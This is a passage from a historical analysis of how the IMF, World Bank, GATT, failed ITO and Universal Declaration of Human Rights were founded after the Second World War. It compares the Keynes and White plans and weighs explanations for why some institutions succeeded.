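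The arrangement left surplus countries with a large and open-ended commitment. Suppose three members, A, B and C, each have a quota of 100, and B and C both use their full overdrafts to buy goods from A. A then holds a credit of 200, twice its own quota, which it can spend only when B and C have something to sell it. Keynes also proposed an annual charge of 1 per cent on the part of a balance above a quarter of the quota, and another 1 per cent on the part above half. A would pay 1.75 plus 1.5, or 3.25 a year, on its credit. The Spectator (1944) called the penalties mild, but thought that charging creditors at all was the plan's revolutionary feature.

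Under White's plan, members paid into a pool and borrowed from it. With the same quotas, A pays in 100, and B and C together can borrow at most 100 of A's money unless A agrees to lend more or sells its currency to the Fund for gold. The final Articles kept this limit. They set the American contribution at $2.75 billion and barred the Fund from raising a member's quota without its consent.

| | Keynes, 1942 | White, 1942–43 | Articles of Agreement |
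|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Overdrafts, in proportion to pre-war trade | A pool of members' subscriptions | A pool of $8.8 billion, if every country on the list joined |
| Obligations of a surplus country | Accept bancor up to the sum of the other members' quotas; pay a charge; discuss remedies with the board | Its subscription | Its subscription; other members may restrict payments in its currency if the Fund declares it scarce |
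| Changes in exchange rates | A persistent debtor may devalue by up to 5 per cent a year; otherwise the board must agree | The Fund approves or rejects every change | The Fund may not object to the first 10 per cent |
| Votes | In proportion to trade, with power for the founders to outvote the rest for five years | Mainly by gold and national income; 25 per cent for the United States | 250 for each member, plus one for each $100,000 of quota; about 28 per cent for the United States |

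The Spectator (1943) observed that Keynes and White had each chosen a formula for allocating votes that suited his own country. White's would have given the United States a quarter of the votes and the whole British Empire less than a fifth. In the final list, Britain, India and the four dominions together had about 25 per cent, so they gained some ground in the bargaining. They gained much less on monetary questions, as the final agreement left out both the charge on creditors and Keynes's proposed international currency, bancor.

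Even Keynes asked less of creditors than of debtors. The board he proposed could require a heavy debtor to devalue, control outflows of capital and hand over gold. A heavy creditor only had to discuss whether to expand demand at home, raise its exchange rate or wages, cut tariffs or lend to poorer countries, and it kept "the ultimate decision in its own hands".

White also gave up a good deal. His April 1942 draft would have let the Fund disapprove of a member's banking or price policies and required members to start cutting tariffs within a year of joining. Mikesell was astounded by how many powers it contained. The Articles did not even let the Fund block a necessary devaluation on the grounds that it disliked the domestic policies behind the devaluation. The United States limited what it might have to pay, and in return other members kept far more control over their own economies than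 White had first intended.

The documents leave little doubt that the American terms prevailed on monetary questions because the United States expected to be the main creditor and Britain needed an American loan. Mikesell adds that most other industrial countries had only governments in exile, which carried little authority, and that the developing world outside Latin America was still dependent on others. Once governments had ratified the Articles, the American delegation stopped bargaining carefully. At the inaugural meeting in Savannah, Georgia, in March 1946, the Fund and the Bank adopted decisions that the American government had already made, including where to put their headquarters.

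Delegates spent much less effort on the Bank than on the Fund. They settled some of the Bank's main issues at Atlantic City with little conflict. The Bank's charter, which the *Bretton Woods Agreement Act* reproduces, authorised capital of $10 billion. It admitted only members of the Fund, so a country that wanted reconstruction loans also had to accept the Fund's currency rules.

### The interwar years in the Articles

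According to a Bank of England history, both plans were attempts to avoid a repeat of the long currency disorder that followed the First World War. Readers can check this by comparing the plans' clauses with *International Currency Experience*, the League of Nations' 1944 diagnosis of that disorder. Ragnar Nurkse, an Estonian-born economist on the League's staff, wrote most of it. *The Adam Klug Memorial Lecture* (Bordo and James, 2001) summarises it in detail.

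Exchange rates are the clearest match. Governments let their currencies float in the early 1920s, and speculation pushed them up and down. Each government then returned to a fixed rate of its own choosing, and Nurkse thought Britain had set the pound too high and France had set the franc too low. British exporters could not cut their costs fast enough to compensate, and *International Monetary Policies* describes a serious depression in their trade. In the 1930s governments devalued again, partly to take markets from one another.

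Nurkse concluded that governments should choose their initial rates together and change them rarely, but that changes had to be possible. He also wanted a system compatible with stable employment and prices at home. The Articles contain a rule for each:

- When a member proposed its first par value, the official rate against gold or the dollar, the Fund had 90 days to object.
- A member could later propose a change only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium". The Fund had to accept the first 10 per cent of change from the initial rate, had 72 hours to answer on the next 10 per cent if the member asked it to hurry, and could take longer over anything beyond that.
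- If the change was necessary, the Fund could not object to it because of the member's "domestic social or political policies".

The Articles never defined "fundamental disequilibrium". This made it easier for governments that disagreed about devaluation to sign, but it caused trouble later.

Capital controls have an equally direct source in Nurkse, who blamed capital movements for the falling currencies of the early 1920s, the wrong exchange rates of the middle of the decade and the devaluations of the 1930s. He had studied in Vienna, where the collapse of the bank Creditanstalt in 1931 set off a wider financial crisis. Article VI allowed members to control capital movements, as long as they did not hold up ordinary payments for trade. It also denied members the Fund's money to cover a large or sustained outflow, and let the Fund ask a member facing one to impose controls. In the 1920s,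 by contrast, governments had been trying to restore a gold standard that included free movement of capital.

The scarce-currency clause dealt with a third complaint. Between the wars, countries with trade surpluses had taken in gold but kept it from raising their domestic prices. Countries with deficits then had to do all the adjusting, by cutting wages and spending. Keynes's remedy was the charge on creditors, and Article VII offered a weaker one. If members wanted more of a currency than the Fund could supply, the Fund had to declare it scarce and ration it. Other members could then temporarily restrict payments in that currency, which would have hurt the surplus country's exporters.

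The scarce-currency clause also follows from White's design. Unlike bancor, the Fund's limited pool of dollars could run out, so the Fund needed a rule for a shortage. Under this rule, the United States accepted that other countries might one day discriminate against its goods, a practice it opposed everywhere else. The Fund never declared the dollar scarce, so the United States never faced such discrimination under the clause.

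Nurkse's study closely matches these rules but cannot have been their source. The League circulated it to the delegations at Atlantic City in the summer of 1944, two months after the Joint Statement had fixed the main terms, and the two plans were more than two years old by then. The study is useful as independent evidence that economists outside the two treasuries had drawn the same lessons from the same events.

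Some of those lessons may have been wrong. Bordo and James report that modern economic historians blame the instability of the 1920s on bad monetary and fiscal policy, think tariffs and especially quotas harmed trade more than devaluation did, and consider Britain's floating pound in the 1930s a clear success. A crisis can convince nearly everyone of a wrong explanation, which negotiators will then write into rules that are hard to change.

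### Prototypes

Most parts of the design existed before the United States entered the war, and several existed before the war began. In *Lessons from the Post-War Economic Order*, a paper for the United Nations University, Franczak (2025) calls these parts prototypes and argues that the post-war order evolved from them.

The Exchange Stabilization Fund, which the United States set up in 1934, bought and sold currencies and made stabilisation loans, mostly to Latin American countries. White drew on his experience with it when he designed the IMF. The fund was purely American, though, and its borrowers had no vote. In the Tripartite Agreement of 1936, the United States, Britain and France agreed to consult on exchange rates, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland joined later. These governments cooperated without setting up an organisation or a common pool of money.

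The 1939–40 plan for an Inter-American Bank was the closest precedent for the IMF and the World Bank. It combined currency stabilisation with public lending for development, and Latin American states were to be members as well as borrowers. White and his staff helped to prepare the plan, and Roosevelt submitted it to Congress in December 1940. Franczak cites the political scientist Eric Helleiner, who describes it as a first draft of Bretton Woods. The plan was partly meant to counter German influence in the region, so the war in Europe had already shaped it. The bank never opened, but within five years Congress had approved the IMF and the World Bank, which were much larger and followed similar lines.

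The League of Nations contributed experience and people. In the 1920s its Financial Committee helped stabilise individual economies, under conditions that Kahler compares to the IMF's, although the money came from commercial lenders. The historian Patricia Clavin's *Securing the World Economy* (2013) makes the fullest case for the League's influence. Several League economists moved to the IMF, and one of them, Jacques Polak, saw the Fund as a continuation of the League's work. Nurkse turned down a senior post there to teach at Columbia University. These links are good evidence that expertise survived the League's failure, but weaker evidence that the League shaped the design of the new institutions, which the two treasuries controlled.

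None of the prototypes combined a pool of money owned jointly by members with binding rules on exchange rates. That combination emerged during the war years, and its separate elements were familiar enough that a small group of officials could write a usable draft in a few months.

### What the depression changed and what the war changed

If the elements were available by 1940, something else had prevented an institution. Kahler's account of the interwar years points to the bankers who governed money. Central banks, many privately owned, ran the gold standard with private banks such as J.P. Morgan. They saw a fixed price of gold as the only alternative to chaos and wanted governments kept out. When Montague Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, proposed an "international corporation" that resembled a small World Bank, others rejected it. The one body they founded, the Bank for International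 Settlements of 1930, was a club for central bankers.

The depression destroyed much of this. International lending collapsed, countries abandoned the gold standard, and governments imposed capital controls and took charge of their central banks. Governments owned only ten of the world's central banks in the early 1930s, but 49 of 75 by 1951. Private finance had lost the power to prevent an intergovernmental fund, and labour-based coalitions that wanted full employment gained influence in Washington and London.

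The depression of the 1930s did not lead to a fund by itself. The London conference of 1933 failed, and governments managed nothing more than the Tripartite Agreement before the war. The First World War had not led to a fund either. Conferences at Brussels and Genoa in the early 1920s endorsed independent central banks, but created no formal institution for consultation and no rules on exchange rates. The IMF followed both a depression and a world war. Three cases can't establish a rule, especially as the United States stayed out of the League of Nations after the first war and led the negotiations during the second. But they count against the idea that a large enough shock will produce an institution by itself.

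The Second World War seems to have removed obstacles between states, much as the depression had removed them within states. It left Britain dependent on American supplies and most of Europe without governments that could bargain effectively, and it drew the United States into planning the peace. The expectation of victory was enough for Britain and the United States to bargain their way to the main terms, which they did before the Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944. Keynes expected victory itself to matter, because he doubted that anyone would ever work out a comprehensive scheme except through "a single act of creation", made possible by the shared purpose and hope that would follow it. Britain's need for money had more to do with the terms than hope did.

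### Testing the mechanisms

Of the five mechanisms, the documents most strongly support a changed distribution of power, at least in its simple form. The United States, the strongest state, led the negotiations and got its terms wherever its money was at stake. The documents give weaker support to Ikenberry's bargain, in which the strongest state accepts unwelcome limits to win consent. The scarce-currency clause and the members' freedom to devalue by 10 per cent were real concessions on paper. But any member could leave the Fund on the day it gave notice, and at Savannah the United States stopped accommodating others once they had ratified.

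The record also fits the view that the war made delay more harmful. White warned in 1942 that it would be "ill-advised, if not positively dangerous" to reach the end of the war unprepared. Britain, which delay would have hurt most, conceded the most. Temporary measures came first, as Fearon's model implies. In November 1943, 44 governments founded the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration, which distributed about $4 billion of aid and closed in 1947, the year the Fund opened for business. But Britain's concessions fit either mechanism equally well, because the war had both ended its financial independence and made it desperate for dollars.

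Discredited ideas and a ready replacement explain more about the content of the rules than power does. American dominance can account for a fund with a limited American contribution, but it cannot account for capital controls, which Wall Street disliked. British and American officials agreed from the outset that governments should be free to pursue full employment within rules against competitive devaluation. Keynes wrote, in a paper he had not intended for publication, that his proposals made no claim to originality and came from "the contemporary climate of economic opinion". Floating exchange rates, the main rival idea, had no sponsor. Gottfried Haberler, another economist who had worked for the League, had shown in 1937 how they could protect a country from foreign slumps, but he had not recommended them, and by 1945 he too accepted the Bretton Woods view. This fits Legro's theory, which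 predicts lasting change when an old idea has been discredited and there is one prominent alternative.

There is less evidence that individuals changed their minds. New York bankers opposed the Fund in 1945 for much the same reasons they would have given in 1925, and the unions had never liked the gold standard. People who already held the new ideas had largely replaced those who held the old ones. The five mechanisms do not quite cover this, because the shift of power that mattered here took place inside countries.

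The attention that a crisis brings explains little about the founding of the IMF and the World Bank. White and his colleagues had worked on currency stabilisation since the 1930s, and the main terms took more than two years to negotiate. Mikesell thinks wartime is a poor time for long-range planning because leaders and the public are busy trying to win, although he grants that people think harder during a war about the mistakes that led to it.

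Britain and the United States both knew that the United States would be a creditor and Britain a debtor, and each wanted rules that suited its position. This is evidence against the idea that they were uncertain about their future positions. They were less able to predict the longer term. By the 1960s, foreign claims on the United States had grown so large that speculators were betting against the dollar. A rule making surplus countries share the burden of adjustment would by then have suited the United States, which had refused it.

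### What lasted

The Fund and the Bank did little of what their founders had planned for the first years of peace. Under its Articles, the Fund was not for relief, reconstruction or war debts, and Mikesell writes that officials knew by 1944 that the two institutions could not meet Europe's needs. In the summer of 1947 Britain made the pound convertible into dollars, as the American loan required, but had to suspend convertibility within weeks because so many holders wanted dollars. The United States then paid for recovery through the Marshall Plan, which began in 1948 and provided about $13.3 billion, one and a half times the Fund's total quotas. Franczak notes that even this was less than 3 per cent of the recipients' combined national incomes, and attributes much of its effect to restored confidence.

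Members also used an exception that the founders had meant to be temporary. The Articles let them keep restrictions on trade payments during a transitional period and required them to consult the Fund about any that remained after five years. The main European currencies became convertible only at the end of 1958, nearly twelve years after the Fund had opened. Scholars therefore disagree about when the system existed. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the first major study of Bretton Woods described the system as having ended by 1949, while one of today's leading scholars thinks it began only in the late 1950s.

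The Bretton Woods exchange-rate system lasted little more than a decade once it began operating as planned. Governments could not agree on what counted as a fundamental disequilibrium and put off devaluing. The delay made it obvious which currencies to bet against, and capital controls failed to stop speculators. In 1971 President Nixon ended the dollar's convertibility into gold, and by 1973 the major currencies were floating. Kahler sees this as part of a general pattern in which the institutions, which belonged to a closed world economy, helped to open it and so weakened the conditions that had let governments control money.

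Both organisations have nevertheless survived, and states have used them. It is harder to establish whether they changed what states did in the early decades, because American aid and Cold War alliances gave European governments other reasons to avoid a repeat of the 1930s. When the par value system ended, the IMF took up other work. If a crisis produces an organisation with money, staff and members, that organisation may therefore achieve something lasting even when the negotiators' main idea fails.

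Dissatisfaction with both institutions is old and widespread. Developing countries demanded a new economic order in the 1970s, and many still object that the IMF and the World Bank ignore national paths to development. The heads of the United Nations and of the IMF itself have called for a "new Bretton Woods moment", while a report by the Chinese Communist Party treats the settlement as something to replace. Yet neither institution has been founded anew. The original Articles required four-fifths of the votes to change the quotas, so the United States, which held more than a fifth, could block any change. As its share fell, members raised the threshold to 85 per cent, which preserved its veto.

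## The GATT and the trade organisation that failed

The Bretton Woods agreements dealt with money and lending and left trade for later negotiations, which produced two texts. Twenty-three governments finished the GATT in Geneva in October 1947. They expected it to be temporary, but it lasted 47 years. A larger group finished a charter for a permanent International Trade Organization (ITO) in Havana in March 1948, but the organization was never established. Both texts followed the same war, and the United States led both negotiations with largely the same partners, so the war alone cannot explain why one succeeded and the other failed.

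### The authority of 1934

Much of the difference goes back to the Depression. In 1933, American exports were 52 per cent of their 1929 volume and 32 per cent of their 1929 value, according to figures from President Roosevelt in Living New Deal's *Reciprocal Trade Agreement Act (1934)*. Congress had always set tariffs itself and had raised them in the Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930. A treaty to lower them needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

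The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act, formally the U.S. Congress's *An Act to amend the Tariff Act of 1930* (1934), removed that obstacle. It let the president sign trade agreements and put them into effect by proclamation, within limits:

- He could not change any duty by more than 50 per cent, or move goods on or off the duty-free list.
- A lower duty applied to imports from every country, but he could withhold it from countries that discriminated against American goods.
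- His authority ran out after three years unless Congress renewed it.

Congress debated the bill for about four months. Opponents called it an unconstitutional transfer of power and questioned whether the agreements were really treaties, as the Council on Foreign Relations recounts in *Who Decides*. When the Act later came up for renewal, the Senate Finance Committee defended it in *Extend the Authority of the President under Section 350* and dismissed the treaty procedure as "cumbrous".

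Cordell Hull, Roosevelt's secretary of state, had proposed a permanent trade congress as early as 1916. But the historian Richard Toye writes in *The International Trade Organization* that nobody in 1934 imagined that the Act could be the basis of an international organisation. The Act's stated purpose was to help American exporters in "the present emergency". By 1938 Hull's agreements covered 60 per cent of American foreign trade. The slump had produced no world trade body, and the London conference of 1933 had failed. But the slump had changed who in Washington could agree to lower tariffs, which mattered again after the war.

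### From the 1945 proposals to Geneva

Hull's agreements were bilateral. During the war, British officials pressed for multilateral talks, partly to stop the Americans from playing Commonwealth countries off against one another. James Meade, an economist in the British government, designed a "commercial union" to accompany Keynes's clearing union, with exceptions for state trading and moderate imperial preference. His plan framed the Anglo-American talks of autumn 1943. By December 1945 the two governments had agreed on proposals for an ITO, which Britain had to accept to receive the American loan.

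The plan always had two parts, the tariff provisions and the trade organisation. *Memorandum by the Department of State to President Truman* (1946) quotes officials as telling him in September 1945 that the tariff provisions would require "broad and substantial use" of the existing trade authority. The organisation itself would need approval from Congress.

At Geneva in 1947, delegates revised the ITO's draft charter and negotiated tariffs at the same time. *The WTO and GATT* (2009) lists the 23 countries, which included India, China, Brazil, Cuba and Czechoslovakia. They held 106 bilateral negotiations in about six months and had accounted for 70 per cent of world trade in 1938, according to the State Department's *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State to President Truman* (1947).

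The World Trade Organization (WTO), the GATT's successor, counts 45,000 concessions affecting $10 billion of trade. Many of these were promises not to raise a duty. The United States' concessions covered $1,776 million of its $2,208 million of imports in 1939, but it cut duties on only $511 million. On the rest it promised to keep existing treatment, mostly for goods that already entered duty-free. Similarly, 63 per cent of the trade covered by the concessions it received directly was in goods that the other country only promised not to treat worse. Such promises still had value because governments in the 1930s had been free to raise tariffs whenever they liked.

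#### The most-favoured-nation rule

The GATT's central rule is that a member which lowers a duty for one country must lower it for all other members. Lawyers call this most-favoured-nation treatment, although no member is favoured over another. If country A agrees with B to cut its duty on imported bicycles from 30 to 10 per cent, it must also charge 10 per cent on bicycles from C, another member.

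| | Price in A of B's bicycle | Price in A of C's bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | $130 | $117 |
| A cuts the duty for B only | $110 | $117 |
| A cuts the duty for B and C | $110 | $99 |

If country A lowers its duty on bicycles only for country B, A's buyers switch from country C to B, even though C makes bicycles more cheaply. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, C gets the lower duty too, so the buyers stay with C and pay less. The rule also prevents A from later giving C a lower rate than B.

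The drawback is that C gains from the bargain without conceding anything, while B may gain nothing and so have little reason to offer anything in return. Negotiators reduced this problem by usually letting the main supplier of a product ask for the tariff cut, so C would have bargained over bicycles. Holding all the negotiations at once also meant that a country that gained from other countries' deals had to make concessions of its own.

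Britain's imperial preferences were a large exception to the GATT's rule of equal treatment. If Britain charged its dominions 20 per cent and everyone else 30 per cent, it could keep the gap of 10 percentage points but not widen it. American negotiators had wanted to eliminate such preferences and threatened to withhold Marshall aid from Britain. The British refused, and the Americans did not carry out the threat. The State Department nevertheless described the freeze as a commitment it had been unable to obtain in earlier agreements.

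#### Provisional application

Truman could cut tariffs by proclamation, but he could not change other American laws. The negotiators therefore divided the agreement into three parts. Part I contained the tariff concessions and the most-favoured-nation rule. Part II contained rules on matters such as quotas, internal taxes and customs valuation, some of which conflicted with American law. Part III dealt with procedure. Under a separate protocol, governments applied Parts I and III in full from January 1948, and Part II only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation". Any government could leave on 60 days' notice.

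The protocol needed eight important trading countries to take effect, and the others could join when their constitutions allowed. Officials expected the ITO's charter to replace most of Part II within a few years.

They also removed anything that looked like an organisation. An earlier draft had provided for an Interim Trade Committee, but Senator Eugene Millikin, a Republican protectionist, objected that this would be a provisional ITO without Congress's approval. The final text provided only for meetings of the "contracting parties". Willoughby's *Confidential Report by the Chairman of the United States Delegation* (1949) records that even in 1949 the United States insisted that they have no secretariat of their own. The contracting parties borrowed staff from the commission that was preparing the ITO, which, according to the United Nations' *The Interim Commission for the International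 Trade Organization*, went on serving the GATT long after governments had given up on the ITO.

### The Havana Charter

The ITO was meant to do much more than cut tariffs. The United Nations' *An Informal Summary of the ITO Charter* (1947) shows that the draft delegates took to Havana had chapters on employment, economic development and restrictive business practices as well as trade policy. Governments could also have taken disputes to the International Court of Justice, whose decisions would have been binding.

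Fifty-six countries attended, by Toye's count, and most regarded themselves as underdeveloped. Many wanted to protect new industries with import quotas and refused to ask the ITO's permission first. As El Salvador's delegate put it, they wanted "unequal treatment for unequally developed countries". The Americans eventually offered them concessions. The ITO would automatically approve quotas in specified circumstances, including for industries that had started between 1939 and 1948. It would also automatically approve new regional preferences that met agreed standards. Each member would have one vote, although the United States had wanted weighted voting.

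Britain opposed much of this. The failure of sterling convertibility in the summer of 1947 had made its government doubt that it could meet the ITO's obligations, so it was asking for exceptions of its own. Here a crisis reduced a government's commitment to an institution. By then the American negotiators had won the support of about fifty other countries, and Britain gave way. Fifty-three countries signed the final act in March 1948.

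Ratification then depended on the United States. In April 1949, Truman asked Congress to authorise membership (Truman, 1949). In May, Harold Wilson, the British trade minister, told his colleagues that informed opinion put the odds "fairly strongly" in favour of Congress approving it. His paper, the Board of Trade's *The Havana Charter for an International Trade Organisation* (1949), also reported that Australia's parliament had approved the Charter on condition that Britain and the United States accepted it.

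Congress never approved the ITO Charter. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, told the cabinet on 21 November 1950 that the ITO "has gotten nowhere in Congress", according to the Truman Library's meeting notes, *Cabinet Meeting, Tuesday, November 21, 1950* (1950). John Steelman, Truman's assistant, suggested giving it up in exchange for votes to continue the tariff authority. In early December, American diplomats told other governments that Truman would drop the ITO and try to strengthen the GATT, following instructions in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (1950). Britain announced in February 1951 that it would not ratify the Charter. The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, wrote in *Trade Charter Discarded* (1951) that the Charter and the ITO "could have no real meaning" without the United States.

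### Why one passed and the other did not

The two texts differed in several ways that probably mattered:

| | GATT | ITO |
|---|---|---|
| American consent | The president, under authority that Congress had already given | A new vote in Congress |
| Scope | Tariffs and rules that protected the value of tariff cuts | Also employment, development, investment, commodities and cartels |
| Participants | 23 | 56 |
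| Commitment | Provisional; exit at 60 days' notice | A permanent organisation |
| Disputes | Other members could release the injured party from its own concessions | Possible referral to the International Court of Justice |

Legal authority best explains why the GATT survived and the Charter failed. American business was divided over the Charter. Protectionists feared an international "superstate", while the National Association of Manufacturers, which favoured free trade, thought the Charter had too many exceptions and protected foreign investment too weakly. Parts of organised labour also opposed it. Support was weakening in the traditionally free-trade South as manufacturing grew there, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Back to the Future*. Many of these groups might have opposed the GATT too, but it could take effect without their support.

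In 1955 governments drafted a much smaller Organization for Trade Cooperation, which would have done little more than administer the GATT. Like the International Trade Organization, it needed the approval of Congress and never came into existence. Narrowing the organisation's scope was therefore not enough to win that approval, at least by the mid-1950s. Throughout the decade, when Congress renewed the president's tariff authority, it added a statement that it was neither approving nor disapproving the GATT.

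The Charter's scope probably mattered in combination with its need for a vote in Congress. Every concession that won over a foreign government at Havana gave someone in the United States another reason to object. Clair Wilcox, an American negotiator, privately told advisers that the Charter was "very one-sided" in favour of the United States, because it mostly restricted practices that other countries used and the United States did not. He could not say so publicly without alienating the countries that still had to ratify the Charter. This is a difficulty for Ikenberry's bargain, because American negotiators accepted limits on their country's power and won other governments' consent, but Congress would not accept the terms.

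Imperial preference explains less. The dispute over it nearly wrecked the GATT and soured relations at Havana, but both texts let it continue. The Cold War helped the GATT but hindered the ITO. Toye thinks that the Geneva tariff talks would almost certainly have failed without the Marshall Plan, which Washington announced during the conference. The plan later drew officials' attention away from Havana, and the Korean War took up Congress's time from June 1950. The ITO had made little progress by then, so the war seems to have ended its remaining chances rather than caused its failure.

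The GATT's easy exit and limited initial commitment also fit Fearon's prediction that states agree more quickly on temporary terms than on permanent ones. This case can't show how much the temporary terms mattered, because the temporary agreement was also the one the president could sign alone.

The comparison is also limited because the two agreements were not independent. The GATT might have been harder to negotiate without the expectation of an ITO. Many governments cared about parts of the Charter that the GATT left out, so the GATT's negotiators added a promise to observe the Charter's general principles while it was pending. Wilson told his colleagues that Britain owed the Geneva tariff bargain to the ITO project. A more ambitious plan may therefore help produce a modest agreement even if the plan fails.

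#### How fast the window closed

Congress approved the Bretton Woods agreements in July 1945, while the war with Japan continued. Governments finished the GATT 26 months after Japan's surrender and the Havana Charter 31 months after it. Truman sent the Charter to Congress 44 months after the surrender and dropped it 64 months after the surrender. If there was a single window for founding these institutions, it closed between the second and the fifth year after the war.

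But Congress was still willing to make large international commitments, and it approved the Marshall Plan in 1948 and the North Atlantic alliance in 1949. Both were responses to a new emergency, the contest with the Soviet Union, whereas the ITO was a response to the trade wars of the 1930s. Party control also explains little, because the Democrats had regained Congress before Truman sent it the Charter. Polls taken in 1947–48 found that 59 per cent of Americans thought it important to have an organisation to increase world trade, but only about a third had heard of the GATT or the trade agreements programme.

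The window for founding an institution seems to close at different times for different decision-makers. Officials with existing authority could still act in late 1947, and foreign governments were ready to join the ITO in 1949. Congress may have become unwilling to approve it by then, or may never have been willing. Nobody asked for its approval in 1945, so its willingness then was never tested. Delay also changed the proposal. The talks grew from 18 countries in London in 1946 to 23 in Geneva and 56 in Havana, and the exceptions multiplied as more countries took part.

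### Whether the GATT changed trade

Survival is only the first test of a lasting institution. The GATT's members certainly used it. At the 1949 session, for example, they voted 14 to 1 against Cuba's claim that the United States needed Cuba's consent to reduce Cuban tariff preferences, and the Cuban delegation walked out. It is harder to establish whether the agreement increased trade.

Many accounts give the average tariff in 1947 as about 40 per cent, which would mean that the GATT cut tariffs enormously before the 1960s. Bown and Irwin (2015), in *The GATT's Starting Point*, found no source for this figure and estimated the level at about 22 per cent. No comparable tariff tables exist for 1947, so they worked backwards:

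1. Before the Kennedy Round of 1964–67, the average tariff of the United States, the European Economic Community, Britain and Japan was about 14 per cent.
2. The first five rounds cut American tariffs by an estimated 26, 3, 4, 3 and 4 per cent.
3. If other countries cut by the same proportions, the share of the 1947 tariff that remained was 0.74 × 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.96, or about 0.64.
4. The starting level was therefore 14/0.64, or about 22 per cent.

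The United States probably made the deepest cuts, so the true starting level may have been lower. Average American tariffs on dutiable imports had already fallen before Geneva, from 37 per cent in 1939 to 20 per cent in 1947, mainly because of inflation. Many duties were fixed sums, so they shrank as a share of the price when prices rose. A duty of $1 is 50 per cent of a $2 price but 25 per cent of a $4 price.

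Bown and Irwin also compared customs revenue as a share of imports across countries from 1944 to 1959. This share fell by 26 to 31 per cent between 1947 and 1950 in what they call the core members (the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia). They found no such fall among other members. However, the core's average had risen steeply between 1944 and 1947, probably because the mix of imports changed after the war, and part of the later fall could be that change reversing.

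Even real tariff cuts had limited effects in those years, because European governments also restricted imports through quotas and currency controls. Bown and Irwin think the early GATT's other achievements, such as making tariffs predictable and giving governments somewhere to settle disputes, may have mattered as much as the cuts.

#### The dispute over membership

Economists usually measure the effect on trade with a gravity equation, which predicts trade between two countries from their size and the distance between them. In simplified form:

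ln(trade) = a + b × ln(GDP₁ × GDP₂) − d × ln(distance) + g × M

M is 1 if both countries are members of the GATT or the WTO, and 0 otherwise. If g is 0.1, two members trade about 10.5 per cent more than the equation would otherwise predict.

In *Do We Really Know That the WTO Increases Trade?* (2004), Andrew Rose applied a fuller version to about 175 countries over 50 years. His main estimate of g was −0.04, or about 4 per cent less trade, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Some of his other specifications gave modest positive effects.

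Judith Goldstein, Douglas Rivers and Michael Tomz replied in *Institutions in International Relations* (2007) that Rose had wrongly counted many participants as non-members. Colonies, newly independent states and provisional members often had rights and duties under the GATT without being formal members. Counting them as non-members makes the difference between the two groups look smaller. After reclassifying them, Goldstein and her colleagues found that the agreement had substantially increased trade.

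Arvind Subramanian and Shang-Jin Wei used formal membership but examined what members had done with it. In *The WTO Promotes Trade, Strongly but Unevenly* (2007), they controlled for each country's general openness to trade and estimated separate effects for different groups of countries and products. They estimated that membership had raised world trade by about 120 per cent, or $8 trillion in 2000 alone. Industrial countries, which had negotiated most of the tariff cuts, accounted for much of the gain. Trade did not increase in sectors that governments had left protected.

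These results conflict less than they appear to. Rose's average includes many developing countries that joined without cutting their tariffs much, which can hide a large effect among the countries that did cut them. The most-favoured-nation rule also makes the effect hard to detect, because members often gave outsiders the same low tariffs. None of the studies can rule out that countries joined because they already wanted to trade more. The evidence still favours a real effect where governments lowered barriers, but its size is very uncertain.

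### The World Trade Organization

Governments finally founded a trade organisation, the WTO, in 1994, after eight years of talks known as the Uruguay Round. It opened in January 1995, taking over the GATT's rules and adding agreements on services and intellectual property. It did not follow a world war or depression, which counts against the claim that major institutions require a crisis. A defender of that claim could reply that the WTO enlarged an existing arrangement, as happened with the FATF in 2001. Congress approved American membership under a procedure dating from 1974 that guaranteed a vote and allowed no amendments. As with the GATT, a decision about procedure taken long before made it easier to get American approval.

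The greatest change was in how disputes are settled. Under the GATT, rulings needed consensus, so the losing government could block them. Under the WTO, a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The loser can appeal to an Appellate Body of seven judges.

Appointing those judges still takes consensus. The United States has blocked new appointments since 2017, arguing that the judges had exceeded their powers, and since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear a case. A government that loses can now stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing, because the Appellate Body cannot hear the appeal. The European Union, China and several other members have agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them. In April 2025 it also announced tariffs that differed by country, departing directly from the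 most-favoured-nation rule.

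## The Universal Declaration of Human Rights: how far the war shaped it

The Universal Declaration needed only a vote in the UN General Assembly, so Congress could not stop it as it later stopped the ITO. The Declaration is the post-war text that people most readily trace to a catastrophe. The UN Human Rights Office's *Universal Declaration of Human Rights at 70* attributes it to a desire to prevent another Holocaust. Historians can check this claim closely against the published drafts and minutes, which fill more than 3,000 pages.

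### From a wartime promise to a vote

In January 1941, almost a year before the United States entered the war, President Roosevelt promised a world with four freedoms: of speech, of worship, from want and from fear. The Allies repeated the promise, but by 1944 the great powers cared more about security, as Quiroga-Villamarín recounts in *Holding Fast to the Heritage of Freedom*. Their plan for the United Nations barely mentioned human rights. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, smaller states, above all Australia and the Latin American countries, got human rights into the UN Charter. Panama wanted to add a full list of rights, but the conference left that to the new organisation.

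The UN's Commission on Human Rights, with 18 member governments, held its first session in January and February 1947. It elected Eleanor Roosevelt, the widow of President Franklin Roosevelt, as chair, Peng-chun Chang of China as vice-chair and Charles Malik of Lebanon as rapporteur. John Humphrey, a Canadian lawyer who directed the UN's human rights staff, finished a draft of 48 articles in early June. A drafting group then asked René Cassin, a French lawyer, to turn it into a more unified text. Cassin wrote a preamble and rearranged the articles, but kept most of the substance of Humphrey's draft. The drafting committee split the project into a declaration of principles and a binding treaty.

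Roosevelt pushed for a short text that ordinary people could understand. Chang argued against basing the rights on any one religion or philosophy, and delegates later rejected proposals from Brazil and the Netherlands to name God or nature as the source of those rights. Malik defended freedom of conscience, including the right to change one's religion. Hansa Mehta of India objected to the phrase "all men", which became "all human beings". Hernán Santa Cruz of Chile pressed for social and economic rights.

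In the autumn of 1948, a committee of the General Assembly under Malik's chairmanship spent more than eighty meetings on the text. The Assembly adopted it in Paris on 10 December, with 48 votes in favour, none against and 8 abstentions. Six of the abstentions came from the Soviet Union and other communist states, which said the text did not go far enough, for example on self-determination or in opposing fascism. South Africa thought it went too far. Saudi Arabia never explained its abstention in public, but it had objected to the right to change one's religion.

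### How the war disappeared from the preamble

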